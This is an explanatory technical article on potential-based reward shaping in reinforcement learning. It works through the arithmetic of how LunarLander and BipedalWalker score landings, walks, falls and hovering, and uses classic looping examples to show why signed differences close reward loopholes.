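# Progress-difference rewards in LunarLander, BipedalWalker and MuJoCo locomotion

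## What is a progress-difference reward, and why does going in circles earn nothing?

A progress-difference reward is the change in some measure of progress since the previous step, given to a learning program on each step instead of the measure itself. The design is common in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, and several of the field's standard practice tasks use it. In LunarLander, a program steers a small craft down to a landing pad. In BipedalWalker, it walks a two-legged robot over uneven ground. In the MuJoCo locomotion tasks, it makes bodies of various shapes run, hop or crawl in the MuJoCo physics simulator.

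Progress-difference rewards are attractive because they add up to zero when the measure of progress ends where it began, so a program gains nothing by going in circles. In real environments, the total can differ from zero because the code adds other rewards and sometimes leaves out a difference.

### The basic terms

The agent is the part of the program that senses and acts. The state describes the situation at one moment. For the simulated bicycle in Randløv's (1998) *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), the state consisted of the frame's lean, the first and second derivatives of that lean, and the angle and turning speed of the handlebars. On each step the agent chooses an action, which for the bicycle was a torque on the handlebars and a shift of body weight. The simulator then computes the next state, and the agent receives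 a reward, which is a single number.

An episode is one run from a starting state until something ends it, such as a fall or a time limit. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. Learning is the search for an optimal policy, which is one with the highest expected return.

Many learners weight early reward more heavily than late reward by multiplying each reward by a discount factor, γ, once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its full value. With γ = 1, the return is the plain sum of the rewards. States, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, rewards and γ together make up a Markov decision process, or MDP. Below, s stands for the state before a step and s' for the state after it.

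The agent learns only from the reward. In Randløv's bicycle task, the only signal was a penalty for falling over, and the agent fell about 500 times on average before it learned to balance. To speed up learning, designers add intermediate rewards, a practice called reward shaping.

### Near the goal, or nearer to it

A designer who wants an agent to reach a goal can reward it for being near the goal or for getting nearer. A line of positions numbered 0 to 10 shows how these rewards differ. The agent starts at 3, the goal is at 10, and the episode ends when the agent gets there.

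On one path, the agent steps forward to position 4 and back to position 3 ten times, which takes 20 steps. On another, it walks straight to the goal in 7 steps. The reward for each step could be (1) the number of the position the agent reaches, (2) 1 for a forward move and 0 for a backward one, or (3) the new position minus the old one, which is negative for a backward move.

| Rule | Forward and back ten times | Straight to the goal |
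|---|---|---|
| Pay for the state | 10 × (4 + 3) = 70 | 4 + 5 + … + 10 = 49 |
| Pay only for forward moves | 10 × (1 + 0) = 10 | 7 |
| Pay the signed difference | 10 × (1 − 1) = 0 | 7 |

Under the first two rules, the agent earns more reward by moving back and forth than by arriving. Rewarding the state fails here because arrival ends the episode, so the agent stops collecting reward. If every episode lasted 20 steps regardless, an agent that walked to 10 and stood there would collect 179, far more than the 70 from moving back and forth, and the rule would work as intended. Fixing the episode length would not help the forward-only rule, because an agent can always step back without penalty and be rewarded again for the same forward move.

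The signed difference has no such loophole, whatever the measure of progress. Call that measure the potential, Φ: a number assigned to each state that expresses how far along the task it is. In the example Φ is just the position. Over an episode that passes through states s₀, s₁, and so on up to s_T, the differences add up to

(Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … + (Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})) = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

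Each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once, leaving only the last value minus the first. This is called telescoping. A closed loop starts and ends in the same state, so its sum is zero.

The total reward doesn't depend on the agent's route or how long it takes. An agent that goes back and forth ten times and then walks to the goal earns 7 in total, the same as one that walks there directly. A plain signed difference therefore gives the agent no reason to delay or to hurry.

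Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, a set of lecture slides from Brown University, also argues the converse for the undiscounted case. If the extra rewards around every closed loop sum to zero, the extra reward must be a difference of potentials, at least where the agent can get from any state to any other. We can build the potential by assigning 0 to one state and giving every other state the total reward along some path from that first state. The choice of path doesn't matter, because any two paths to the same state can be closed into loops by the same return path, and since both loops sum to zero, the two paths must have the same total reward.

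### The bicycle that rode in circles

The forward-only rule failed in a well-known early experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), described in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. Their agent had to balance on a simulated bicycle while driving it to a particular place. According to their account, quoted in Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, they first rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent drove in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it earned reward on the roughly half of each circle that approached the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

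The story has changed somewhat in the retelling. In Parr's version, the extra reward was for balancing, and the agent circled because turning towards the goal risked a fall. That would be a different fault, because a bonus for every moment upright does not reward a change in anything. The designer would have no missing penalty for negative changes to restore.

Klassen simplifies the bicycle example to a row of four positions with a goal at the end. Every move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives +100, and the designer adds 3 for each move toward the goal. One move forward and one back then total (−1 + 3) − 1 = +1, so a bicycle that goes back and forth for long enough collects more reward than one that reaches the goal. If the designer also subtracts 3 for each backward move, the two moves total −2, the same as without the designer's additions.

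Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues reproduced this problem in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, using a 20 × 20 grid with the start and goal in opposite corners. The task gave a reward only at the goal. An added hint gave 1 for every action "right" or "down", the two directions that lead to the goal, and each episode ended at the goal or after 10,000 steps. Over 50 runs of 100 episodes each, the agent with this hint got worse with practice as it discovered the cycle. At their discount factor of 0.99, alternating right and left forever earns about 50 in hint rewards, while the direct route of about 40 moves earns a little over 30. The direct route is therefore better only if the reward at the goal is large enough to make up the difference.

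### The theorem of 1999

A year after the bicycle paper, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned the repair into a general result. Take any task with reward R and choose any potential Φ. To the reward for each move from s to s', add

F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

Then a policy is optimal with the added term if and only if it is optimal without it. This holds even if the potential is wildly wrong about which states are promising. This form of reward is called potential-based shaping.

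The γ in front of Φ(s') is there because the learner discounts. What the agent receives one step later counts for γ times as much, so the potential of the state it enters has to carry the same factor if it is to cancel when the agent leaves again (a plain difference does not cancel exactly for a learner with γ below 1). The discounted sum is

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

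If the process never ends and Φ is bounded, the first term on the right goes to zero. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which is fixed before the agent acts.

With discounting, a trip round a loop need not earn exactly zero shaping reward, as Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. Single steps on the loop may earn a positive reward, but the agent cannot raise its total by looping instead of standing still. Take the line of positions again, with γ = 0.9. The step from 3 to 4 earns 0.9 × 4 − 3 = 0.6, and the step back earns 0.9 × 3 − 4 = −1.3, which discounts to −1.17, so the loop totals −0.57. An agent that stands still at 3 for two steps receives −0.3 twice, the second time discounted to −0.27, which also totals −0.57.

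Klassen sets out a proof that does not go through whole episodes. Write Q(s, a) for the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. These values satisfy the Bellman equation, which splits the return into the next reward and everything after it:

Q(s, a) = E[ R + γ max Q(s', a') ],

where E is the average over possible next states and the maximum runs over next actions a'. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides. Inside the average, add γΦ(s') and take it away again. The result is

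Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max (Q(s', a') − Φ(s')) ].

This is the Bellman equation of the altered task, whose reward is R + F, with Q − Φ in place of Q. So the optimal values of the altered task are the original ones minus Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action available in s, subtracting it does not change the ranking of the actions, and the best action stays the same. The altered task's values for any policy are also the original ones minus Φ(s), so nearly optimal policies remain nearly optimal.

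Ng and colleagues also proved that the potential-based form is necessary when the designer knows nothing about how the task's states follow one another. For any added reward that is not potential-based, somebody can construct a task in which it changes the optimal policy. The original proof constructed such a task by choosing suitable transition probabilities, according to Grześ (2017) in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends the result to designers with certain kinds of partial knowledge of the dynamics. But the theorem does not show that a non-potential reward does harm in a particular task. Grześ notes that other rewards are harmless for specific transition probabilities, such as rewards whose expected value is the same for every action in every state.

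In a second experiment by Harutyunyan and colleagues, the task was to keep a pole upright on a moving cart for as long as possible, and the hint gave a bonus for pushing the cart towards the side on which the pole leaned. This hint is not potential-based either, but it did less damage than the one in the grid, because an endless cycle is roughly what the designer wants in a balancing task. It was not perfectly safe, since a policy that held the pole exactly upright would be ideal in the original task but would collect none of the bonus. So if a reward term in a benchmark with fixed physics is not potential-based, its effect in that benchmark still has to be checked.

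### A hint, or the objective itself

So far the difference has been a hint added to some other reward, such as the 100 for reaching the goal. In that role, the choice of potential affects how fast the agent learns. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with such hints makes the same updates as one without them whose initial value estimates include the potential. A potential-based hint is therefore like a first guess about which states are good. The ideal guess is the true optimal value of each state, which makes the optimal values in the altered task zero everywhere and leaves almost nothing to learn. A terrible guess wastes effort, as Parr says, but the damage is limited because, by the theorem, the optimal policy does not change.

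Running tasks use the same arithmetic for a different purpose. The potential is the robot's position along the track, so the differences add up to the distance covered, which is what the designers want. The difference is the objective itself, rather than a hint added to a separate task reward.

The policy invariance theorem is of little use for a running task. With R = 0 and the full potential-based form, every policy in an endless process would have a return of −Φ(s₀), so a robot lying on its back would do as well as one that runs. This is consistent with the theorem, because all policies are also equally good under the original reward of zero. A running task gives the learner something to optimize only because the final position stays in the sum. The rewards still telescope, as in the difference form, so a robot that rocks back and forth is rewarded only for its net displacement.

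### Why the last potential matters

The process without end also hides a difficulty for hints. Most training runs in episodes, and there the term γ^T Φ(s_T) does not fade away. Grześ writes the return with shaping as

U_Φ = U + γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀),

where U is the return without shaping and s_N is the state in which the episode stops after N steps. The starting potential is harmless because no action affects it. The final one does depend on the agent's actions, since these decide where the episode ends, and so it can change which policy is best.

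His example has an agent one step away from two endings. The first gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1000; the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. The agent's current state has a potential of 0. Without shaping, the second ending is better. With shaping, the first is worth 1000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the first when γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1. Almost every learner uses a discount factor well above that.

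The remedy is to set the potential of the final state to zero. The last step then pays −Φ(s), where s is the state the agent is leaving, which cancels the potential the agent had built up. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each potential the agent receives is subtracted on the next transition, but a nonzero potential at the final state would never be subtracted because no transition follows it.

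Grześ had earlier proposed setting the last shaping reward to zero, but found that this does not work. If the final step gives no shaping reward, the sum stops one state earlier and leaves the potential of the second-to-last state. The same fault would then recur whenever two endings were reached from states with different potentials.

Giving every final state the same constant potential is also safe when γ = 1, because it adds the same amount to every episode. With discounting, only zero works, because a constant C adds γ^N C, which depends on the episode's length N. The 1999 theorem avoided this problem because, in the undiscounted case, it assumed one absorbing end state that every episode reaches. Tasks with a time limit don't meet that assumption, because any state the agent is in when time runs out is a final state in Grześ's equation, and the same state may be an ordinary one in the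 next episode.

Some designers keep the final potential on purpose. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) explains that when a task gives reward only at the goal, setting the final potential to zero gives every episode that misses the goal the same return, however close it came. Keeping the final potential gives near misses a different return from hopeless attempts, but the optimal policy is then no longer guaranteed to stay the same.

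### Three tests for a reward term

When an environment's code pays for progress, three questions decide how much of the above applies to it.

1. Is the term a signed difference? It has to charge for lost ground at the same rate as it pays for gained ground. The bicycle reward fails here, and so does a bonus for merely being in a good state.
2. Does the code pay the whole difference on every step, including the last? Suppose the agent on the line walks from 3 to 9 and then falls into a pit at 0, which ends the episode. The full sum is −3. If the code leaves out the final difference of −9, the agent keeps +6 for an episode that ended in the pit. A fixed penalty of 5 in place of that difference still leaves it with +1, more than it would get for standing still.
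3. Does the end value belong to the objective? After telescoping, Φ(s_T) remains in the return. For a runner whose position is the point of the exercise, it should. Where the potential was only a hint towards something else, the final value should be zero, or else the agent has a reason to end its episodes wherever the hint happens to be highest.

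## How does LunarLander score a landing?

LunarLander rewards the agent for changes in a potential that is highest when the craft stands still and upright at the centre of the landing pad. It also penalises firing the engines, and it gives +100 for coming to rest and −100 for a crash. The ±100 replaces the last change in potential, so the other changes add up to the potential just before the final step minus the initial potential. This difference is large enough to decide which of two safe landings scores higher.

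### The potential

LunarLander first appeared in Gym, OpenAI's library of practice tasks, and is now part of Gymnasium, its successor. Klimov's *lunar_lander.py*, Gym's source code for LunarLander-v2, simulates the craft with Box2D, a two-dimensional physics engine, at 50 frames per second. Each frame is one step. The agent can do nothing, fire the main engine under the craft, or fire one of two small side engines that turn it. In a continuous variant, the agent sets throttles instead.

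The code computes the potential, under the name "shaping", as

Φ = −100 × distance − 100 × speed − 100 × |angle| + 10 × legs.

Here distance is how far the craft is from the centre of the pad, angle is its tilt in radians, and legs is the number of legs touching the ground (0, 1 or 2).

Distance and speed are in scaled units. The sideways position x runs from −1 at the left edge of the screen to 1 at the right edge, with 0 at the centre of the pad. The height y is about 0 when the craft stands on the pad, and one unit of y is half the height of the screen. The conversion factors in Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander*, the documentation page for the released version, make one unit of x equal to 10 of the simulator's units of length and one unit of y equal to about 6.67. Speeds have separate conversion factors, so moving sideways at one simulator unit per second lowers Φ by 20 points, and moving vertically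 at the same speed lowers it by about 13.

Φ depends on the craft's angle but not on its rate of spin. Box2D's angle continues past a full turn, and the code never wraps it, so a craft that rolls over once and comes upright again has an angle of 2π. Φ is then 628 points lower than before the roll, although the craft looks the same on the screen. The agent can get those points back only by rolling the other way.

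### One step

On each step, the code moves the simulation forward by a fiftieth of a second and computes the new potential. It subtracts the old potential, then subtracts 0.30 times the main engine's power and 0.03 times the side engine's power. In the ordinary version with four actions, an engine's power is either 0 or 1.

For example, a craft might be upright and directly above the pad at a height of 0.5, sinking at a scaled speed of 0.4, which is 3 simulator units per second. Based on the constants in the file, gravity adds 0.2 units per second to the sinking speed each frame, and firing the main engine for one frame removes about 0.35 on average (the code varies the thrust at random).

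| | Before | After a frame with the engine on | After a frame with it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 0.500 | 0.491 | 0.490 |
| Speed | 0.400 | 0.380 | 0.427 |
| Φ | −90.00 | −87.15 | −91.71 |
| Change in Φ | | +2.85 | −1.71 |
| Engine cost | | −0.30 | 0 |
| Reward | | +2.55 | −1.71 |

The craft gets closer to the pad whether the engine is on or off. With the engine off, it still loses reward, because the penalty for gaining speed is larger than the reward for getting closer. The fuel penalty is small compared with these changes in reward, so even an agent that looks only one step ahead has a reason to brake.

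After computing this reward, the code checks whether the episode has ended. It sets the reward to −100 if the craft's body has touched the ground or x has reached 1 or −1. Contact by the legs alone does not count as a crash. The code sets the reward to +100 if Box2D has put the craft to sleep, which it does with objects that have come to rest.

### The step inside reset()

At the start of an episode, there is no earlier potential to subtract. The code handles this in reset(), the function that prepares a new episode. It clears the stored potential, builds the terrain and the craft, and then takes one step with the engines off. This step gives no reward, but it stores the first value of Φ. The agent receives only the observation from this step. If the stored value had started at 0 instead, the agent's first reward would have been about −141 or lower, before it had done anything.

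The craft starts at the top of the screen, at a scaled height of 1.41, so its distance term is −141. The code also gives it a random push before the hidden step, so the first Φ includes the speed from that push. Given the size of the push and the mass of the craft, the speed term lowers the first Φ by up to about 100 more points, and by about 50 on average. An agent recovers these points by stopping the craft, so two equally good landings can differ by close to 100 points because of the push alone.

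This also answers a question that a learner, toontalk, raised on the forum of DeepLearning.AI, an online course provider. The agent in a course notebook did nothing in the initial state and received a reward of about 1.10, although the notebook listed no reward for doing nothing. Another user replied that the craft had moved a little closer to the pad, but the constants suggest that it was moving away. In the first frames, gravity's effect on the craft's speed changes the reward by up to 2.7 points per frame, more than the change in height does. A craft that starts by sinking therefore loses reward if the agent does nothing. The positive reward must have come from a craft that the random push had sent upward and gravity was slowing down.

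### Twenty bounces

The leg terms are the clearest example of how the difference form works. When a leg touches the ground, Φ rises by 10 and the agent receives +10. While the leg stays on the ground, its contribution to Φ remains at 10, so it adds no further reward. If the leg lifts off, Φ falls by 10 and the agent receives −10. According to a comment beside the formula in *lunar_lander.py*, the purpose is to give a negative reward for losing contact after landing.

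Suppose instead that each leg contact added 10 points and lifting off subtracted none. Bouncing twenty times would then add 200 points on one leg, or 400 on both. The documentation defines an episode as solved at 200 points, so an agent could reach that score by hopping without ever coming to rest. The bicycle reward has the same flaw, but for driving towards the goal rather than touching down.

Under the real code, a leg that touches down and lifts off twenty times earns 200 − 200 = 0 points. If it then touches down again and stays on the ground, the craft keeps 10 points for that leg, the same as if it had landed once. The speed and height terms also cancel when the craft returns to the same height at the same speed, so a bounce changes the total only by the fuel penalty.

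### What the documentation describes

Readers of Gymnasium's documentation could easily miss that a leg loses its 10 points when it leaves the ground, because the page mentions this in its version history but not in its list of rewards. According to that list, the reward "for each step" is higher the closer the craft is to the pad and the slower it moves, lower the more it tilts, and 10 points higher for each leg in contact with the ground. Read literally, this rewards the craft for its current state at every step.

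If the environment rewarded the craft's state on every frame, a craft standing on both legs would collect 20 points per frame, or 10,000 over 500 frames. The agent would then have a strong incentive never to let the craft come to rest, because that ends the episode. A craft hovering at its starting height would lose 141 points per frame, so an agent that could not yet land would do best to crash quickly and take the −100 penalty. The actual code rewards the change in state between frames, so the standing craft gets its 20 points once and the hovering craft loses points only for fuel.

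Older descriptions were more accurate on this point. According to Gym's *Lunar Lander*, an earlier documentation page, a craft loses reward when it moves away from the pad, and getting from the top of the screen to rest on the pad is worth about 100 to 140 points. Plangym, a Python library that builds a faster LunarLander on top of Gymnasium's and repeats its reward code, has a comment with the same figures. In that comment, the craft "loses reward back" when it moves away, as it would under a signed difference. The distance term alone gives 141 points for the descent, close to the top of that range.

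### The replaced last step

The code that handles the end of an episode replaces the final step's reward with ±100, so the last change in Φ and the last engine penalty are not counted. The release documentation also describes the ±100 as an "additional" reward, wording that the development version of Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander* corrects.

For an episode that ends with a landing or a crash, the return without discounting is therefore

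Φ(s_{T−1}) − Φ(s₀) − engine costs ± 100,

where s_{T−1} is the state just before the final step.

The omission hardly matters for a landing, because the craft is already at rest one frame before Box2D puts it to sleep, so the missing change in Φ is close to zero. It matters much more in a crash. A craft that falls from its starting height with the engines off reaches the ground after about 70 frames at a scaled speed of about 1.83, so its speed term just before impact is −183. If the code added the last difference to the −100, the craft would earn up to 183 points for being stopped by the ground, and the whole episode would total roughly 141 − 100 = +41. Because the −100 replaces the last difference, the total is about −142.

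So leaving out the last difference helps here, because the agent gets no credit for braking against the ground. It also does the kind of harm described in the previous section, because the agent keeps the progress it made before the crash. A craft that descends under control and then hits the pad a little too hard has already collected most of its 141 points for the approach, and a fixed penalty of 100 does not cancel them.

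If neither ending occurs within 1000 steps, Gymnasium cuts the episode off. The reward for the last step is then the usual difference, without the +100 or −100.

The code awards the +100 whenever the craft comes to rest, whether or not it is on the pad, and the development documentation confirms this. The two flags mark the pad's edges at x = −0.2 and x = 0.2, but the reward code never uses those positions. The pad affects the score only because the reward depends on the craft's distance from the pad's centre. On level ground, a craft at rest beside a flag scores 20 points less than one at the centre, and the score does not jump at the pad's edge.

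### A full episode

The table below gives approximate returns for a craft that starts with Φ = −141 and gets no random push. According to a comment in the source code, the fuel penalty for a typical landing by the built-in hand-written controller is about 30 points, equivalent to firing the main engine for 100 frames. The table uses that figure for the landings, the hard landing and the flight off the side. The second column shows the last value of Φ that counts towards the return. The last column excludes changes in Φ, leaving only the engine penalties and the final reward.

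| Outcome | Last Φ | Gain in Φ | Engines | Final payment | Return | Without shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rests at the centre of the pad | +20 | +161 | −30 | +100 | 231 | 70 |
| Rests at x = 0.5 | −30 | +111 | −30 | +100 | 181 | 70 |
| Hits the pad at speed 0.5 | −50 | +91 | −30 | −100 | −39 | −130 |
| Falls onto the pad, engines off | −183 | −42 | 0 | −100 | −142 | −100 |
| Flies off the side at speed 0.5 | −223 | −82 | −30 | −100 | −212 | −130 |
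| Hovers just above the pad to step 1000 | −10 | +131 | −172 | none | −41 | −172 |
| Hovers at the starting height to step 1000 | −141 | 0 | −172 | none | −172 | −172 |

The craft stays upright in every row. The score for the landing at x = 0.5, halfway from the centre of the pad to the edge of the screen, is calculated for level ground at the height of the pad. In the game, the terrain there is random, and resting on a slope of 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) would lower the score by 10 points. The craft that leaves the screen does so at its starting height, at a distance of √(1² + 1.41²), or about 1.73, from the pad. The two crash rows leave out the 20 points the craft can earn if its legs touch the ground before its body does.

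Hovering for 1000 steps loses about 172 points. The main engine has to fire on about 57 per cent of frames to balance gravity, which is about 572 frames at a penalty of 0.30 points each. The height makes no difference, because a craft that starts at rest and ends at rest in the air has to cancel the same total pull of gravity whether it stays at the top or first descends to the pad. Hovering loses no fewer points in the continuous version, because the penalty and the thrust both rise in proportion to the throttle.

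The random push raises most of these returns because the agent earns points for removing the extra speed. With an average push and the same fuel penalty, a landing at the centre scores about 280 and a landing at x = 0.5 scores about 230. Both are above 200, the threshold for solving the task, so a solving score is good evidence that the craft landed but weak evidence that it landed on the pad.

Hovering above the pad scores about 100 points more than falling onto it and almost the same as hitting it at moderate speed. An agent that has learned to stay up but not to touch down safely therefore has little to gain from trying to land, unless it succeeds often enough. If hovering scores −41, a good landing 231 and a fall −142, trying to land beats hovering on average when more than about 27 per cent of attempts succeed and the rest end in falls. Trained agents do hover in practice, as the section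 on observed exploits describes.

In another near miss, which loses fewer points, the craft can stand on the pad but fire a side engine now and then, which keeps Box2D from putting it to sleep. It misses the +100 but keeps its 161 points of progress and finishes at around 130. The +100 is the agent's main incentive to switch the engines off.

### How the versions differ

According to the version history in Gymnasium's documentation, v1 of LunarLander introduced the leg terms in the reward, +10 for contact and −10 for losing it. It also added leg contact to the agent's observations, rescaled the reward so that the target score became 200, and made the initial push harder.

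The entry for v2 is "count energy spent", which refers to the penalties for firing the engines. These penalties give the agent a reason to hurry, which the potential does not. Without them, hovering just above the pad until step 1000 would return +131, and a craft that hovered for most of the episode before landing would score as much as one that came straight down. With them, each second in the air loses about 9 points. Gym 0.24 later added optional wind and turbulence to v2 without changing the environment's version number, so LunarLander-v2 scores can come from different physics if someone switched the wind on.

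None of the listed changes in v3 affects the reward. The environment now draws a new starting point for the wind pattern at every reset, so one episode's wind does not carry over into the next. Gymnasium's developers also fixed a bug that made runs with the same settings give different results, and widened the stated limits on the observations. gmgn, an independent Rust library that mirrors LunarLander-v3, uses the same potential and engine penalties, and replaces the last reward in the same way. The arithmetic above should therefore hold for both v2 and v3.

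### Which outcomes the shaping re-ranks

One variant of the environment keeps the parts of the reward separate. MO-Gymnasium is a library for multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which the agent receives several rewards at once and the user decides how to weigh them. In MO-Gymnasium's *MO-Lunar-Lander*, the reward is a list of four numbers:

1. the outcome, +100 for a successful landing and −100 for a crash
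2. the shaping reward
3. the fuel cost of the main engine
4. the fuel cost of the side engines.

Each fuel entry has a documented range of −1 to 0, which is wider than the usual penalties of 0.30 and 0.03 require. Whether the four numbers add up to the original reward depends on how the code scales the fuel entries and how it handles the shaping entry on the last step.

The last column of the table shows that, without the shaping, both landings would score 70 under the standard fuel penalties. An agent would have no reason to prefer the pad, and any fuel used to reach it would be wasted. With the shaping, the landing at the centre scores 50 points more than the other. That would offset the penalty for 167 extra frames of the main engine, more than the whole descent normally uses. The best policy therefore changes from landing wherever takes the least fuel to flying to the pad.

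The shaping also reverses the order of some failures. Without shaping, falling with the engines off scores −100, the best of the failures in the table because it uses no fuel, and hovering for the whole episode scores lowest. With shaping, hovering low over the pad and hitting the pad at moderate speed both score about 100 points more than the fall, and flying off the side scores lowest. The two landings score higher than all the failures with or without shaping.

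Shaping that served only as a training aid would not change how these outcomes rank. If the code set the potential to zero at the end of every episode, the condition from the previous section, the shaping would add the same 141 points to every row. The landings on and off the pad would tie again at 211 each, and the fall would again score above hovering. Klimov's code keeps the final potential, which is the only part of the reward that favours the pad over any other place to land. The shaping is therefore part of LunarLander's objective, even though its name and form suggest a training aid.

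## How does BipedalWalker score a walk?

BipedalWalker rewards a two-legged robot for the ground it covers. The potential is the position of the robot's body along the course, minus a small penalty for leaning. Each step's reward is the change in that potential, minus a penalty for using the motors. If the robot falls, the reward for that step is replaced with −100. Reaching the end of the course earns no bonus. Walking the whole course earns 364 points for progress, and solving the task requires 300, so a robot that solves it can lose at most 64 points for motor use and leaning.

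The formulas and constants below come from gmgn's Rust code, which is described in the source as mirroring BipedalWalker-v3. They fit the official description in Gymnasium's *Bipedal Walker*, which mentions points for moving forward, a small deduction for torque and −100 for a fall but gives no formula. gmgn's tests check that episodes run and end but do not compare its rewards with those of the Python original, so small discrepancies are possible.

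### Distance and lean

The potential is

Φ = 130 × x / 30 − 5 × |angle|.

Here x is the horizontal position of the hull (the code's name for the robot's body) in the simulator's units of length, and angle is the hull's tilt in radians. The 30 is a scale constant. Each unit of forward movement is therefore worth about 4.33 points, or roughly 9 points per body length, since the hull is about 2.1 units long.

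The robot has four motors, one at each hip and knee, and on each step the agent sets a number between −1 and 1 for each motor. The reward is

Φ(s') − Φ(s) − 0.00035 × 80 × (|a₁| + |a₂| + |a₃| + |a₄|),

where a₁ to a₄ are the agent's four numbers and 80 is the maximum torque of a motor. One motor at full torque costs 0.028 points per step, and all four cost 0.112.

Suppose the robot moves forward at 3 units per second while its hull tips from 0.10 to 0.12 radians, and the absolute values of its four motor settings add up to 1.5. At 50 steps per second, it advances 0.06 units in one step, which adds 0.26 points. The extra tilt subtracts 0.10 and the motors subtract 0.042, which leaves a reward of about 0.12. If the hull tips back to 0.10 radians on the next step, the robot regains the 0.10 points it lost for tilting.

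The observations contain no coordinates, so the agent cannot observe its horizontal position x. They do include the hull's horizontal speed, which largely determines how much x changes in one step, so the agent can predict most of its reward from what it observes. It could not do this if the environment rewarded x itself.

gmgn treats the start of an episode differently from LunarLander. Its reset function also runs one hidden step, but it does not store the potential, so the agent's first real step earns no progress and costs only torque. The robot starts almost at rest, so the omission hardly changes the total.

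### Why a lean costs points only once

A robot that tips its hull from level to 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) loses 1 point. If it walks the rest of the course at that angle, it loses no more points for the lean, because its tilt no longer changes. If it straightens up, it gets the point back. If the hull starts level and the robot doesn't fall, the angle term adds up to −5 times the final tilt over the whole episode.

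If the code deducted 5 × |angle| on every step, a constant lean of 0.2 radians would lose the robot 1 point per step, or 1600 points over 1600 steps. That is more than four times the reward for walking the whole course, so a robot that could not hold its hull straighter would score higher by falling at once. Under the real reward, the same lean loses 1 point in total, which equals the reward for moving forward 0.23 units, about a tenth of a body length.

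Descriptions of the posture term do not always make this clear. *Causal-Paced Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a variant of the task with evenly spaced stumps and lists a "stability reward" for keeping a stable hull posture while walking. That wording suggests a reward for the posture itself. If the variant keeps the formula above, a robot that walks with a perfectly steady hull gets zero reward from this term.

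The documentation of PettingZoo, a library of multi-agent environments, describes a reward closer to the difference form. In its Multiwalker task, bipedal robots carry a package together, and each receives −5 times the change in its head angle. Read literally, this formula would reward a robot for tilting in the negative direction. BipedalWalker uses the absolute value of the angle, so it penalizes leaning forward and leaning back equally.

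### What the motors cost

The motor penalty grows with each step and does not telescope, so the agent cannot recover any of it by reversing a movement.

The penalty depends on the agent's setting for each motor, not on the work the motor does. The sign of the setting determines which way the motor turns, and its size determines the most torque the motor may use. The penalty is the same whether the motor needs all of that torque or only part of it. It is also linear in the size of the setting, so full torque for one step is penalized as much as half torque for two. Jerky movements that switch a motor back and forth therefore get the same penalty as smooth ones if the settings have the same average size.

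Gymnasium's version history lists "count energy spent" as the change in v2 and lists no reward change in v3. As in LunarLander, the energy penalty gives the agent a reason to finish sooner. A robot that runs its motors at an average of a quarter of full torque saves 1.4 points for each second it cuts from its walk. Discounting also favors speed, but it is part of the learning algorithm, not the environment.

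### How much of the 364 points can a robot keep?

The ground consists of 200 segments, each 14/30 (about 0.467) units long. The robot starts at the tenth segment, where x = 4.67, and the episode ends when the hull passes the 190th, where x = 88.67. The course is therefore 84 units long, and the progress on it is worth

84 × 130 / 30 = 364 points.

Gymnasium limits the normal version to 1600 steps, or 32 seconds, so the robot has to average about 2.6 units per second to finish. Running all four motors at full torque for 1600 steps would subtract 179 points, so a robot that finished this way would score only 185. To reach 300 points with a level hull at the end, a robot that uses all 1600 steps can average at most about 36 per cent of full torque. A robot that keeps every motor at full torque has to finish within 571 steps to reach 300, averaging more than 7 units per second.

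The documentation gives the reward for moving forward as "300+ points up to the far end", which fits a total of 364 before the motor penalty. The robot earns these points along the way, and the step that crosses the line earns an ordinary difference of a fraction of a point. A comment in gmgn reads "+300 for reaching the far end", which wrongly suggests that the code beneath it adds a bonus on arrival.

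The robot can score 300 without reaching the end. Without the penalty for motor torque, it would need to cover only 69 of the 84 units. At a quarter of full torque for all 1600 steps, it would need to cover almost 80.

### Falling and finishing

The code sets the reward to −100 if the hull touches the ground or the robot backs off the left edge of the course (x < 0). As in LunarLander, this value replaces the last difference. The replacement matters much less here, because Φ has no speed term and the impact does not raise it by much. A time step of walking earns about a quarter of a point.

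The points from all earlier steps stay in the return. A fall loses the points earned by walking 23 units, or about 27 per cent of the course, so a robot that falls after that point can still finish with a positive score. Backing off the left edge scores worse than falling at the start because the robot first loses 20 points for moving backward.

The table compares undiscounted returns in the normal version. It leaves out the angle term, which would lower the returns for the falls by a few points. "Quarter torque" means the motors average a quarter of their maximum torque, which subtracts 0.028 points per step.

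| Outcome | Progress | Motors | Final payment | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls at once | 0 | 0 | −100 | −100 |
| Stands still to step 1600, quarter torque | 0 | −45 | none | −45 |
| Stands still to step 1600, no torque | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |
| Walks half the course in 800 steps, then falls | +182 | −22 | −100 | 60 |
| Walks half the course in 800 steps, then stands to step 1600 | +182 | −45 | none | 137 |
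| Falls just before the end at step 1600 | +364 | −45 | −100 | 219 |
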